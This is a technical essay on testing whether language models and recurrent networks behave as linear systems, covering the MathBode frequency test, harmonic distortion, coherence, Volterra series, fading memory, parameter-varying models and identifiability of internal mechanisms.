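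The two results mirror each other because the sweeps that start at 120 and 240 degrees pass through the same values in opposite directions. A memoryless model must therefore have equal gains and opposite phase errors in the two sweeps, apart from any effect of rounding in the last digit of p. A real lag would have the same sign in both. The comparison requires no new experiments if the signed errors for each sweep are available, but Wang's table averages their absolute values, so a lead of 19 degrees and a lag of 19 degrees appear as an average error of 19 degrees.

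Even when every start phase is zero, averaging can produce errors between 0 and 180 degrees. If one sweep in four has an error of 180 degrees and the others have none, the mean is 45 degrees. This probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's average of 4.5 degrees on compound interest, because that would require one reversed sweep in 40. More likely causes are nonzero start phases and small differences between a hosted model's answers to identical prompts, which can occur even at temperature 0.

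Even the direction of the reported lag is uncertain. The September 2025 version of Wang's paper and the later version use the sine and cosine coefficients in opposite orders to calculate phase, so a lag under one formula is a lead under the other. The tables of absolute errors are the same in both versions.

In the later version, Wang calls the sine wave "an analytical probe rather than an LTI assumption". This is a good reply to the objection that language models are not linear, since anyone can fit a sine wave to any series of numbers. It doesn't answer the objection about memory, because "lag" and "low-pass" describe how a system responds to faster change, and no model in this test is exposed to any change from one prompt to the next.

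Wang also argues that a frequency test is natural because transformers trained on arithmetic represent numbers with sines and cosines. But those waves run along the number line, so their frequency determines how the representations of 4 and 5 differ, whereas MathBode's frequency determines how soon the experimenter's list returns to the same number.

### Harmonic distortion

An LTI system adds no new frequencies to a sine wave, so new frequencies in the settled output are a sign of nonlinearity or of coefficients that change over time. MathBode measures the second harmonic, the part of the output at twice the input's frequency.

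Take the memoryless rule y = u + 0.2u², with u = sin θ. Since sin²θ = (1 − cos 2θ)/2, the output is

y = 0.1 + sin θ − 0.1 cos 2θ

The second harmonic has 10% of the amplitude of the first. Engineers call this harmonic distortion. Doubling the input u raises it to 20%.

Wang finds the most distortion in compound interest and pairs of linear equations. A correct solver would also produce some distortion, because most of the exact answers are not linear in p. For example, the solution of px + 3 = 27 is 24/p, which has a distortion of about 1.25% when p varies between 3.9 and 4.1. MathBode's dataset also includes variation five times as large, which raises the distortion to about 6%. Distortion is evidence of a fault in the model only if it differs from the exact solver's.

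Distortion doesn't reveal memory either, since the rule above has 10% distortion and no memory, while the 0.9 system has memory and no distortion. Wang recommends separating memory from nonlinearity with sweeps that contain several frequencies at once, or with chirps, whose frequency changes steadily. If the model answers each prompt separately, it has no memory between prompts for these inputs to reveal.

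### A sine wave inside one conversation

To give the model something to remember, an experimenter could put all 64 questions into one continuing conversation, where the model can see the earlier questions and its own answers. Suppose that each answer is then pulled part of the way towards the previous one:

y_t = 0.8 y*_t + 0.2 y_(t−1)

Here y*_t is the exact answer. This is an LTI system with the exact answers as its input. Once the effect of the first few questions has died out, its response is:

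| Cycles per sweep | Gain | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.4° |
| 2 | 0.99 | 2.8° |
| 4 | 0.98 | 5.4° |
| 8 | 0.92 | 9.4° |
| 16 | 0.78 | 11.3° |

This is a real low-pass response with a growing lag, and the lag has the same sign at every start phase.

As a control, the experimenter asks the same questions in shuffled order in one conversation, then puts the answers back in their original order before fitting the sine wave. In the example, shuffling makes the previous answer unrelated to the current one, so over many shuffles the gain averages about 0.8 at every frequency and the lag averages about zero. If the model's mistakes depended only on p, shuffling would change nothing. Asking each question separately, as MathBode does, is a useful second control because it shows how much seeing any earlier questions changes the model's answers.

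At 16 cycles with a start phase of zero, every value of p has appeared by the fourth question, so the model could copy its earlier answers from then on. A wave whose period is not a whole number of questions avoids most exact repeats.

The model might also recognize the sine wave and guess the next answer without solving the problem. Shuffling removes this pattern too, so a difference between the ordered and shuffled runs could come from guessing or from a pull towards the previous answer. Replacing an occasional value of p with an unexpected one would help distinguish the two. A guess would follow the expected wave, whereas the pull in the example would leave the answer 80% of the way from the previous answer to the correct one.

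The test is a simulation if the model's own answers stay in the conversation, and a series of one-step predictions if the correct answers replace them. The model may also improve as it sees more examples, which would make the system time-varying. Fitting the two halves of a long run separately would reveal this.

The letter-counting experiment of Xue and colleagues was a continuing conversation, unlike MathBode, but it used only the final answer. A sine test would record an answer at every turn, so it could also show whether the model's response changes as the conversation grows.

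## How can one tell that a linear description has failed, and what can replace it?

A linear model fits almost any record to some degree, so a good fit to one set of inputs is weak evidence that a system is linear. The simplest checks need no fitting. They compare two runs that differ only in a disturbance and take the difference between the outputs as the response. Subtracting removes constant terms and, in a linear system, the effects of everything else the runs share.

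### Doubling, adding and moving the input

The first test is to double the disturbance and see whether the response doubles. A pulse of 0.1 moves the resting tanh unit by 0.0997 and a pulse of 0.2 moves it by 0.1974, a ratio of 1.98. Pulses of 1 and 2 move it by 0.762 and 0.964, a ratio of 1.27. Doubling repeatedly until the ratio is too far from 2 gives the range of disturbance sizes for which a linear description is adequate.

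Some nonlinear systems pass this test. For example, if y = |u|, doubling u doubles y. Reversing the sign of u reveals the nonlinearity, because a linear system's output would also change sign, but y stays the same.

The next check is to add two disturbances. It takes four runs: one with neither disturbance, one with each alone, and one with both. The interaction is

y_both − y_first − y_second + y_neither

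and it is zero in any linear system, even a time-varying one. It is large for "not" and "bad" in the sentiment networks. As in the word-swap tests, averages over many pairs should use absolute values.

Neuroscientists use the same comparison. *A radial map of multi-whisker correlation selectivity in the rat barrel cortex* compares a neuron's response when the whiskers move together with the sum of its responses to single whiskers. Among neurons that preferred correlated movement, 76% had a combined response larger than the sum. Selecting neurons with that preference makes a high percentage likely, so the figure doesn't describe the whole cortex.

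We can then repeat the same disturbance later in the text and after different earlier words. If the response depends only on position, a linear time-varying system can still describe it, but no linear system can describe a response that depends on which words came before. Those words are the same in the runs with and without the disturbance, so in a linear system their effect would cancel when we subtract one output from the other. Moving a passage later requires adding text before it, which changes both position and context. To separate the two effects, we can compare several fillers of the same length with fillers of different lengths.

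### Coherence

Coherence measures how much of the output a linear system could explain at each frequency:

γ²(ω) = |S_yu(ω)|² / (S_uu(ω) S_yy(ω))

S_uu and S_yy are the average power of the input and output at frequency ω. S_yu is the average product of the output's component at ω and the complex conjugate of the input's. It is large only if the gain and phase stay nearly the same across the record. *H-bonds in Crambin* (2022) describes coherence as the fraction of the output's power that is linearly related to the input.

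*Calculations of Frequency Response Functions (FRF) Using Computer Smart Office Software* (2012) lists nonlinearity, noise, other inputs and poor frequency resolution as possible causes of a coherence below 1. A network without random sampling has almost no noise, but the words that the experimenter isn't studying count as other inputs.

An input can be important even when its coherence with the output is low. If u is Gaussian noise and y = u², the coherence is zero, although u determines y completely. Estimated coherence can also be misleadingly high. An estimate from a single segment of data is always exactly 1, and with 20 segments, even unrelated signals average about 1/20.

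A sine wave of fixed size also gives a coherence of 1 at its own frequency, because the distortion goes to other frequencies. Schoukens and Ljung recommend a repeating signal made of waves at some, but not all, odd multiples of a base frequency. If the input contains multiples 1, 3 and 7, squaring it produces only even multiples, while cubing it produces odd ones, including the missing 5 (7 − 1 − 1 = 5). Output at multiples absent from the input therefore reveals distortion, and whether those multiples are even or odd shows what kind it is. A linear time-varying system can also produce output at these multiples, but that output doubles when the input doubles.

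Schoukens and Ljung tried this test on a circuit that imitates a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. The distortion was about 10% of the output at a low input level and dominated the output at a high one. The test suits a state-space layer, whose input is a stream of numbers, but it can't be run directly on words.

### Predicting new interventions

The hardest check is to predict what an intervention will do before trying it. Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon (2016), in *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting*, fitted a linear model to the same kind of circuit using random noise of steady strength, then tested it on noise that slowly grew stronger. The model did well at first, but its errors became very large once the input exceeded the level in the fitting data.

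The usual error bars did not show that the linear model was wrong. When Schoukens and colleagues fitted it separately to ten stretches of data, the results varied about 1.6 times as much as the standard formula predicted. That formula treats the leftover error as noise unrelated to the input, but the error from a wrong model depends on the input. For a linear fit to y = u³ with Gaussian input, the true variance of the estimate is seven times the formula's value, so the error bars should be about 2.6 times as wide. Schoukens and Ljung advise repeating the experiment with fresh inputs and measuring the spread of the estimates directly. For a language model, that means refitting the linear description on different texts.

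Predicting a language model's response to unseen text is an easier test of a linear description than predicting its response to an unseen intervention. When two words tend to occur together, a description that attributes the effect of one to the other may still predict responses to ordinary text well. The error appears only when someone changes one of the words and leaves the other alone. A useful set of held-out interventions would include new words, new distances and new pairs, and the description should at least predict their effects better than a baseline that assumes no change.

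### The best linear approximation depends on the input

A nonlinear system still has a linear system that comes closest to it. The best linear approximation is the one with the smallest mean squared output error for a stated class of inputs. At each frequency, ignoring the restriction to past inputs, it equals S_yu/S_uu. If we approximate a memoryless system by y = gu and the input averages zero, it reduces to

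g = E[yu] / E[u²]

where E means the average over inputs.

Take y = u³ and a Gaussian input of variance s². The average of u⁴ is 3s⁴, so g = 3s². Linearizing at zero gives a gain of zero, because the cube is flat there. The fitted gain therefore describes the system and the test signal together, and doubling the signal's size quadruples it. Even with the variance fixed, the gain depends on how the input's values are distributed:

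| Input with variance s² | Fitted gain | Share of output power explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3s² | 60% |
| Uniform | 1.8s² | 84% |
| Sine wave | 1.5s² | 90% |
| s or −s at random | s² | 100% |

In the last row the cube looks linear because a straight line through zero passes through both points. The same thing happens when an experimenter swaps only two words at one position. A straight line fits any two responses exactly, so detecting nonlinearity requires a third word or a second position.

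The gain also depends on inputs that are not being studied. Schoukens and Ljung show that if y = (u + w)³, where w is an independent Gaussian input of variance r², the gain for u becomes 3s² + 3r². In a language model, the rest of the text is such an input, so the average effect of a word at one position can change when the surrounding text becomes more varied, even if the word comes from the same list.

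### Volterra series and fading memory

A Volterra series keeps the linear convolution and adds products of past inputs:

y_t = c + Σ a_i u_(t−i) + Σ b_ij u_(t−i) u_(t−j) + Σ d_ijk u_(t−i) u_(t−j) u_(t−k) + …

The coefficient b_ij gives the combined effect of the inputs i and j steps ago, beyond their separate effects. With 100 lags and one input channel, there are 100 first-order coefficients, 5,050 second-order ones and 171,700 third-order ones, counting each combination once. With 768 channels, as in the smallest GPT-2, there are about 2.9 billion second-order coefficients for each output.

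Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*, established which systems such a series can approximate. A system has fading memory if there are positive weights w_k, falling towards zero with age k, that meet the following condition. For every input u and every tolerance ε there is a δ such that, if another input v satisfies

|u_(t−k) − v_(t−k)| w_k < δ for every k,

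the two outputs at time t differ by less than ε. Without the weights, this would be ordinary continuity, which requires the inputs to be close throughout the past. With them, the inputs can differ a good deal long ago.

Boyd and Chua prove that a finite Volterra series can approximate any time-invariant system with fading memory to any chosen accuracy. In discrete time, the approximation holds at all times and for all inputs below a chosen size, and the series needs only a finite number of past inputs. In continuous time, the inputs must also not change too fast. The theorem doesn't limit how many terms the series needs, and Boyd and Chua knew of no general way to find the series from input and output records. *Exponentially Fading Memory Signature* (2025) still describes this as a challenge and proposes a different expansion built from path signatures, which is easier to compute.

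The theorem does not cover systems that store a value permanently. Boyd and Chua's example is a peak-hold system, whose output is the largest input so far. If it receives one pulse of height 1 after a long stretch of zero input, its output rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. The output of a finite Volterra series must eventually return to c, its value before the pulse. Since c can't be close to both 0 and 1, the error is at least ½ at some time. The same argument excludes a latch, such as a network that holds a bit until the next pulse arrives.

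For texts of limited length the exclusion matters less, because earlier theorems covered finite intervals. But the series may still need terms of too high an order to be practical. If the inputs are +1 and −1, the product u_1 u_2 … u_n gives the parity of the number of −1s, so a series can represent parity with a single term of order n. For random inputs, no term of lower order is correlated with the answer, so a second-order fit to a parity task on 100 tokens would show no relationship between the inputs and the answer.

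Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits*, describe circuits with fading memory as a very wide class that still excludes "truly nonlinear behavior". Schoukens and Ljung list chaos, sudden jumps and oscillations that continue without an input among the behaviours that models with fading memory can't reproduce. All of these need feedback around the nonlinearity. One sign of such feedback is that the poles of the best linear approximation move when the input's size or average changes.

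Moving poles don't rule out a Volterra series. The tanh unit's pole moves when its constant input changes, but if two copies receive the same input, each step shrinks the difference between their states by at least a tenth, so the unit has fading memory. *State-space fading memory* (Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for continuous-time, time-invariant systems with bounded inputs. If two runs with the same input always converge, and different inputs can push them apart only by a limited amount, Boyd and Chua's approximation theorem applies. Researchers test for this convergence when they give a language model two different openings followed by the same words, though only over the lengths they try.

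A linear memory can make the series much cheaper. Boyd and Chua also prove that an LTI system followed by a polynomial in its state is enough for the approximation. Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026), in *HiPPO Zoo*, store the recent input in a HiPPO state s and compute

y = β_0 + β_1·s + sᵀ β_2 s

With 16 state variables, the quadratic term has 136 distinct coefficients, however many lags the state covers. On a benchmark system with only second-order interactions, a linear readout failed, but the quadratic readout recovered the correct pattern of interactions. A small neural network reading the same state also learned the task, but more slowly and without making the pattern visible. The benchmark suits the quadratic readout because it has no interactions above second order.

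### Letting the coefficients vary

A parameter-varying model keeps the linear state equations and lets their matrices depend on a scheduling variable p_t:

h_t = A(p_t) h_(t−1) + B(p_t) x_t, with y_t = C(p_t) h_t

For an aircraft, p_t might be speed and altitude. If p_t comes from outside the system, the model is linear time-varying. *Efficient identification of linear, parameter-varying, and nonlinear systems with noise models* (2025) also covers the "self-scheduled" case, where the model computes p_t from its own state and input. A Mamba layer is self-scheduled. Switching linear models are a special case in which p_t takes only a few values.

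A parameter-varying model can be far more compact than a Volterra series. When a token in Mamba has a large step size and erases most of the state, the parameter-varying model needs only a small A(p_t) at that token. A Volterra series has to represent the erasure with products between that token and every earlier input, plus higher-order products when several tokens affect the decay.

The parameter-varying form is so flexible that fitting it exactly can be trivial. *Nonlinear parameter-varying embeddings for nonlinear state estimation* (2026) rewrites the equations of a two-jointed robot arm in this form, for example by writing sin q as (sin q / q) × q and treating sin q / q as a coefficient. The result is exact, but like Golden's frozen maps, it doesn't give the response to a small change in q. A parameter-varying model is informative when it needs only a few scheduling variables and those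 variables also work on new inputs.

Another approach is to fit ordinary linear models at several operating points and interpolate between them. *Data-Driven Modeling of Photosynthesis Regulation Under Oscillating Light Condition* (2025) starts from frequency responses measured around different average light levels and uses the average level as the scheduling variable. A slow filter can track that average while the light fluctuates around it. This approach is harder to apply to text, because one word can change the operating point before the response to the previous word has developed.

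Separately fitted models may also use different coordinates for the state. Suppose one fit gives two modes with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, and another finds the same modes in the opposite order. Averaging the two matrices gives 0.7 for both modes, so time constants of 9.5 and 1.4 steps both become 2.8, even though the two models describe the same system. Schoukens and Ljung call keeping track of the coordinates an important difficulty. Jacobians calculated from one recurrent network avoid this problem because they all use the network's own units as coordinates.

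Sometimes a linear description works again once time is measured differently. For a tank with a varying flow, Schoukens and Ljung suggest measuring time by the amount of liquid that has passed through. One of Goffinet and colleagues' models applies the same idea to memory. It multiplies the whole rate of change of the state by a positive number g(t), so the model is LTI when time is measured by the running total of g. When they trained it to copy certain tokens and ignore the filler between them, g stayed low during the filler and rose sharply at the tokens to be copied. The full model is still nonlinear, because a small neural network computes g from the input and the state.

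### Discrete tokens and correlated text

Doubling a word has no clear meaning. An experimenter can double a change in its embedding, or make a very small change, but the resulting vector usually isn't the embedding of any word and may be unlike any input the model was trained on.

One compromise is to move in a straight line from one word's embedding to another's and plot the output along the way. Only the endpoints are real inputs, so a bend in the middle may not affect the model's behavior in use, but it shows why a derivative may mispredict the effect of replacing one word with the other. Suppose the output is an S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))), where α goes from 0 at the first word to 1 at the second. Extrapolating from the slope at the first word gives a total change of 0.07, but the actual change is 0.99.

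What counts as linear also depends on how we represent the words. We could give each word in the vocabulary its own input, equal to 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise. A linear model can then assign any effect to any word at each distance, and only interactions between positions can make it fail. If the inputs are embeddings instead, a linear model must also give similar effects to words with similar embeddings. The four-run test of two word swaps works with either representation and uses only real words.

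Correlation between words causes a different problem. It can make a system with no memory, such as y_t = x_t, appear to have one. If the inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9^k at distance k, averaging the product of y_t and x_(t−k) gives 0.9^k, which is exactly the impulse response of the 0.9 system. Fitting all the distances together removes this false memory. In text, though, useful context can extend over hundreds of tokens, and a fit that stops at 100 may attribute the effects of earlier words to those 100 tokens.

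Even a fit to all distances can go wrong when the system is nonlinear. Let e_t be +1 or −1 at random, let the input be u_t = e_t + 0.5e_(t−1), and let the system be the memoryless cube, y_t = u_t³. Since e_t² = 1, multiplying out gives

y_t = 1.75e_t + 1.625e_(t−1)

Writing this in terms of u gives

y_t = 1.75u_t + 0.75u_(t−1) − 0.375u_(t−2) + 0.1875u_(t−3) − …

The linear model is exact for these inputs, and its coherence is 1. It has a gain of 2.25 for a constant input and 0.25 for the fastest alternation, so it looks like a low-pass filter with several steps of memory, although the real system has none. Schoukens and colleagues demonstrate the same effect with filtered uniform noise. With Gaussian noise, the fitted response stays flat however they filter the noise.

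Neuroscientists face this problem when they estimate which features of a sight or sound drive a cell. *A Generalized Linear Model for Estimating Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields* explains that a standard method is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the inputs have an elliptically symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian, even when the cell applies just one linear filter followed by a fixed nonlinearity. In *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*, Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008) note that several existing methods corrected for correlations in natural stimuli but none corrected for their asymmetry, and they developed one that does. Text is even further from Gaussian noise. Swapping one word while keeping the others fixed breaks the correlation between that word and its context, but may produce a sentence that nobody would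 write.

### When the model looks something up

Averaging can fail even when every intervention is clean. Suppose a model finds an earlier appearance of the current word and copies the word that came after it. The copied word is equally likely to be at any of N positions. In each text, changing the copied word changes the output fully and changing the word at any of the other N − 1 positions does nothing, so the kernel over these positions is a single spike. Averaged over texts, the kernel is 1/N at every position.

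With N = 100, a model that averages all 100 words has this same flat kernel. If the inputs are independent and have equal variance, the kernel explains all of the averaging model's output but only 1% of the copying model's. As with word-swap windows, the spread of the weights across texts would distinguish the two models. At each position, the weight's standard deviation is zero for the averaging model and about 0.1 for the copying model.

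A better analysis measures each word's distance from the match instead of from the end of the text. The average response is then a spike of height 1 just after the match. A further test is to change the current word so that it matches a different position. The spike should move to just after the new match, which a fixed kernel can't predict.

If each word has its own input, so that x_t·x_i is 1 when two words are the same and 0 otherwise, and there is exactly one match, we can write the lookup as

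y_t = Σ (x_t·x_i) x_(i+1)

where the sum runs over the earlier positions i. This is a third-order Volterra series, with the same coefficient at every distance. A general third-order fit would have to find this pattern among an enormous number of possible terms. A model with the comparison built in, as attention has, needs almost no coefficients.

### Finding where the mechanism is

A model that predicts every output correctly may still misdescribe the network's internal workings, because an invertible change of state coordinates leaves an LTI system's responses unchanged. The same is true of nonlinear systems, where any invertible function of the state can serve as a new state. Engineers call this a limit on identifiability, meaning what the data can determine.

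Collecting more input and output data doesn't reveal what a system's state variables do. Sivaranjani and colleagues describe an approach that defines a system as the set of all input and output records it can produce, without choosing a state. For an LTI system with one input and two state variables, a single sufficiently varied record of 23 steps is enough to test whether any given ten-step record could have come from the same system. Someone with that record knows everything about the system's behaviour over ten steps but still can't tell what either state variable does.

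For example, a system might have two units that keep 0.9 and 0.5 of their values at each step. If we replace these units with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, each new unit keeps 0.7 of its own value and receives 0.2 of the other's. No input–output test can distinguish the two systems if B and C are changed to match. But the slow memory is in one unit of the original system and is spread across both units of the new one.

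We can tell which system we have by inspecting the weights or by intervening on a unit. If we hold the slow unit at zero in the first system, the remaining time constant is 1.4 steps. In the second system, it is 2.8 steps whichever unit we hold at zero. In a trained network, we can use the weights to see which memories are possible, and interventions can show which ones the network uses, as when Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the modifier directions from their GRU.

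Interventions have their own weaknesses. Setting a unit to zero may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, so replacing the unit's value with one from another ordinary run is often a fairer test. If two parts of the network carry the same information, removing either one alone may leave the output unchanged, even though removing both would destroy the memory.
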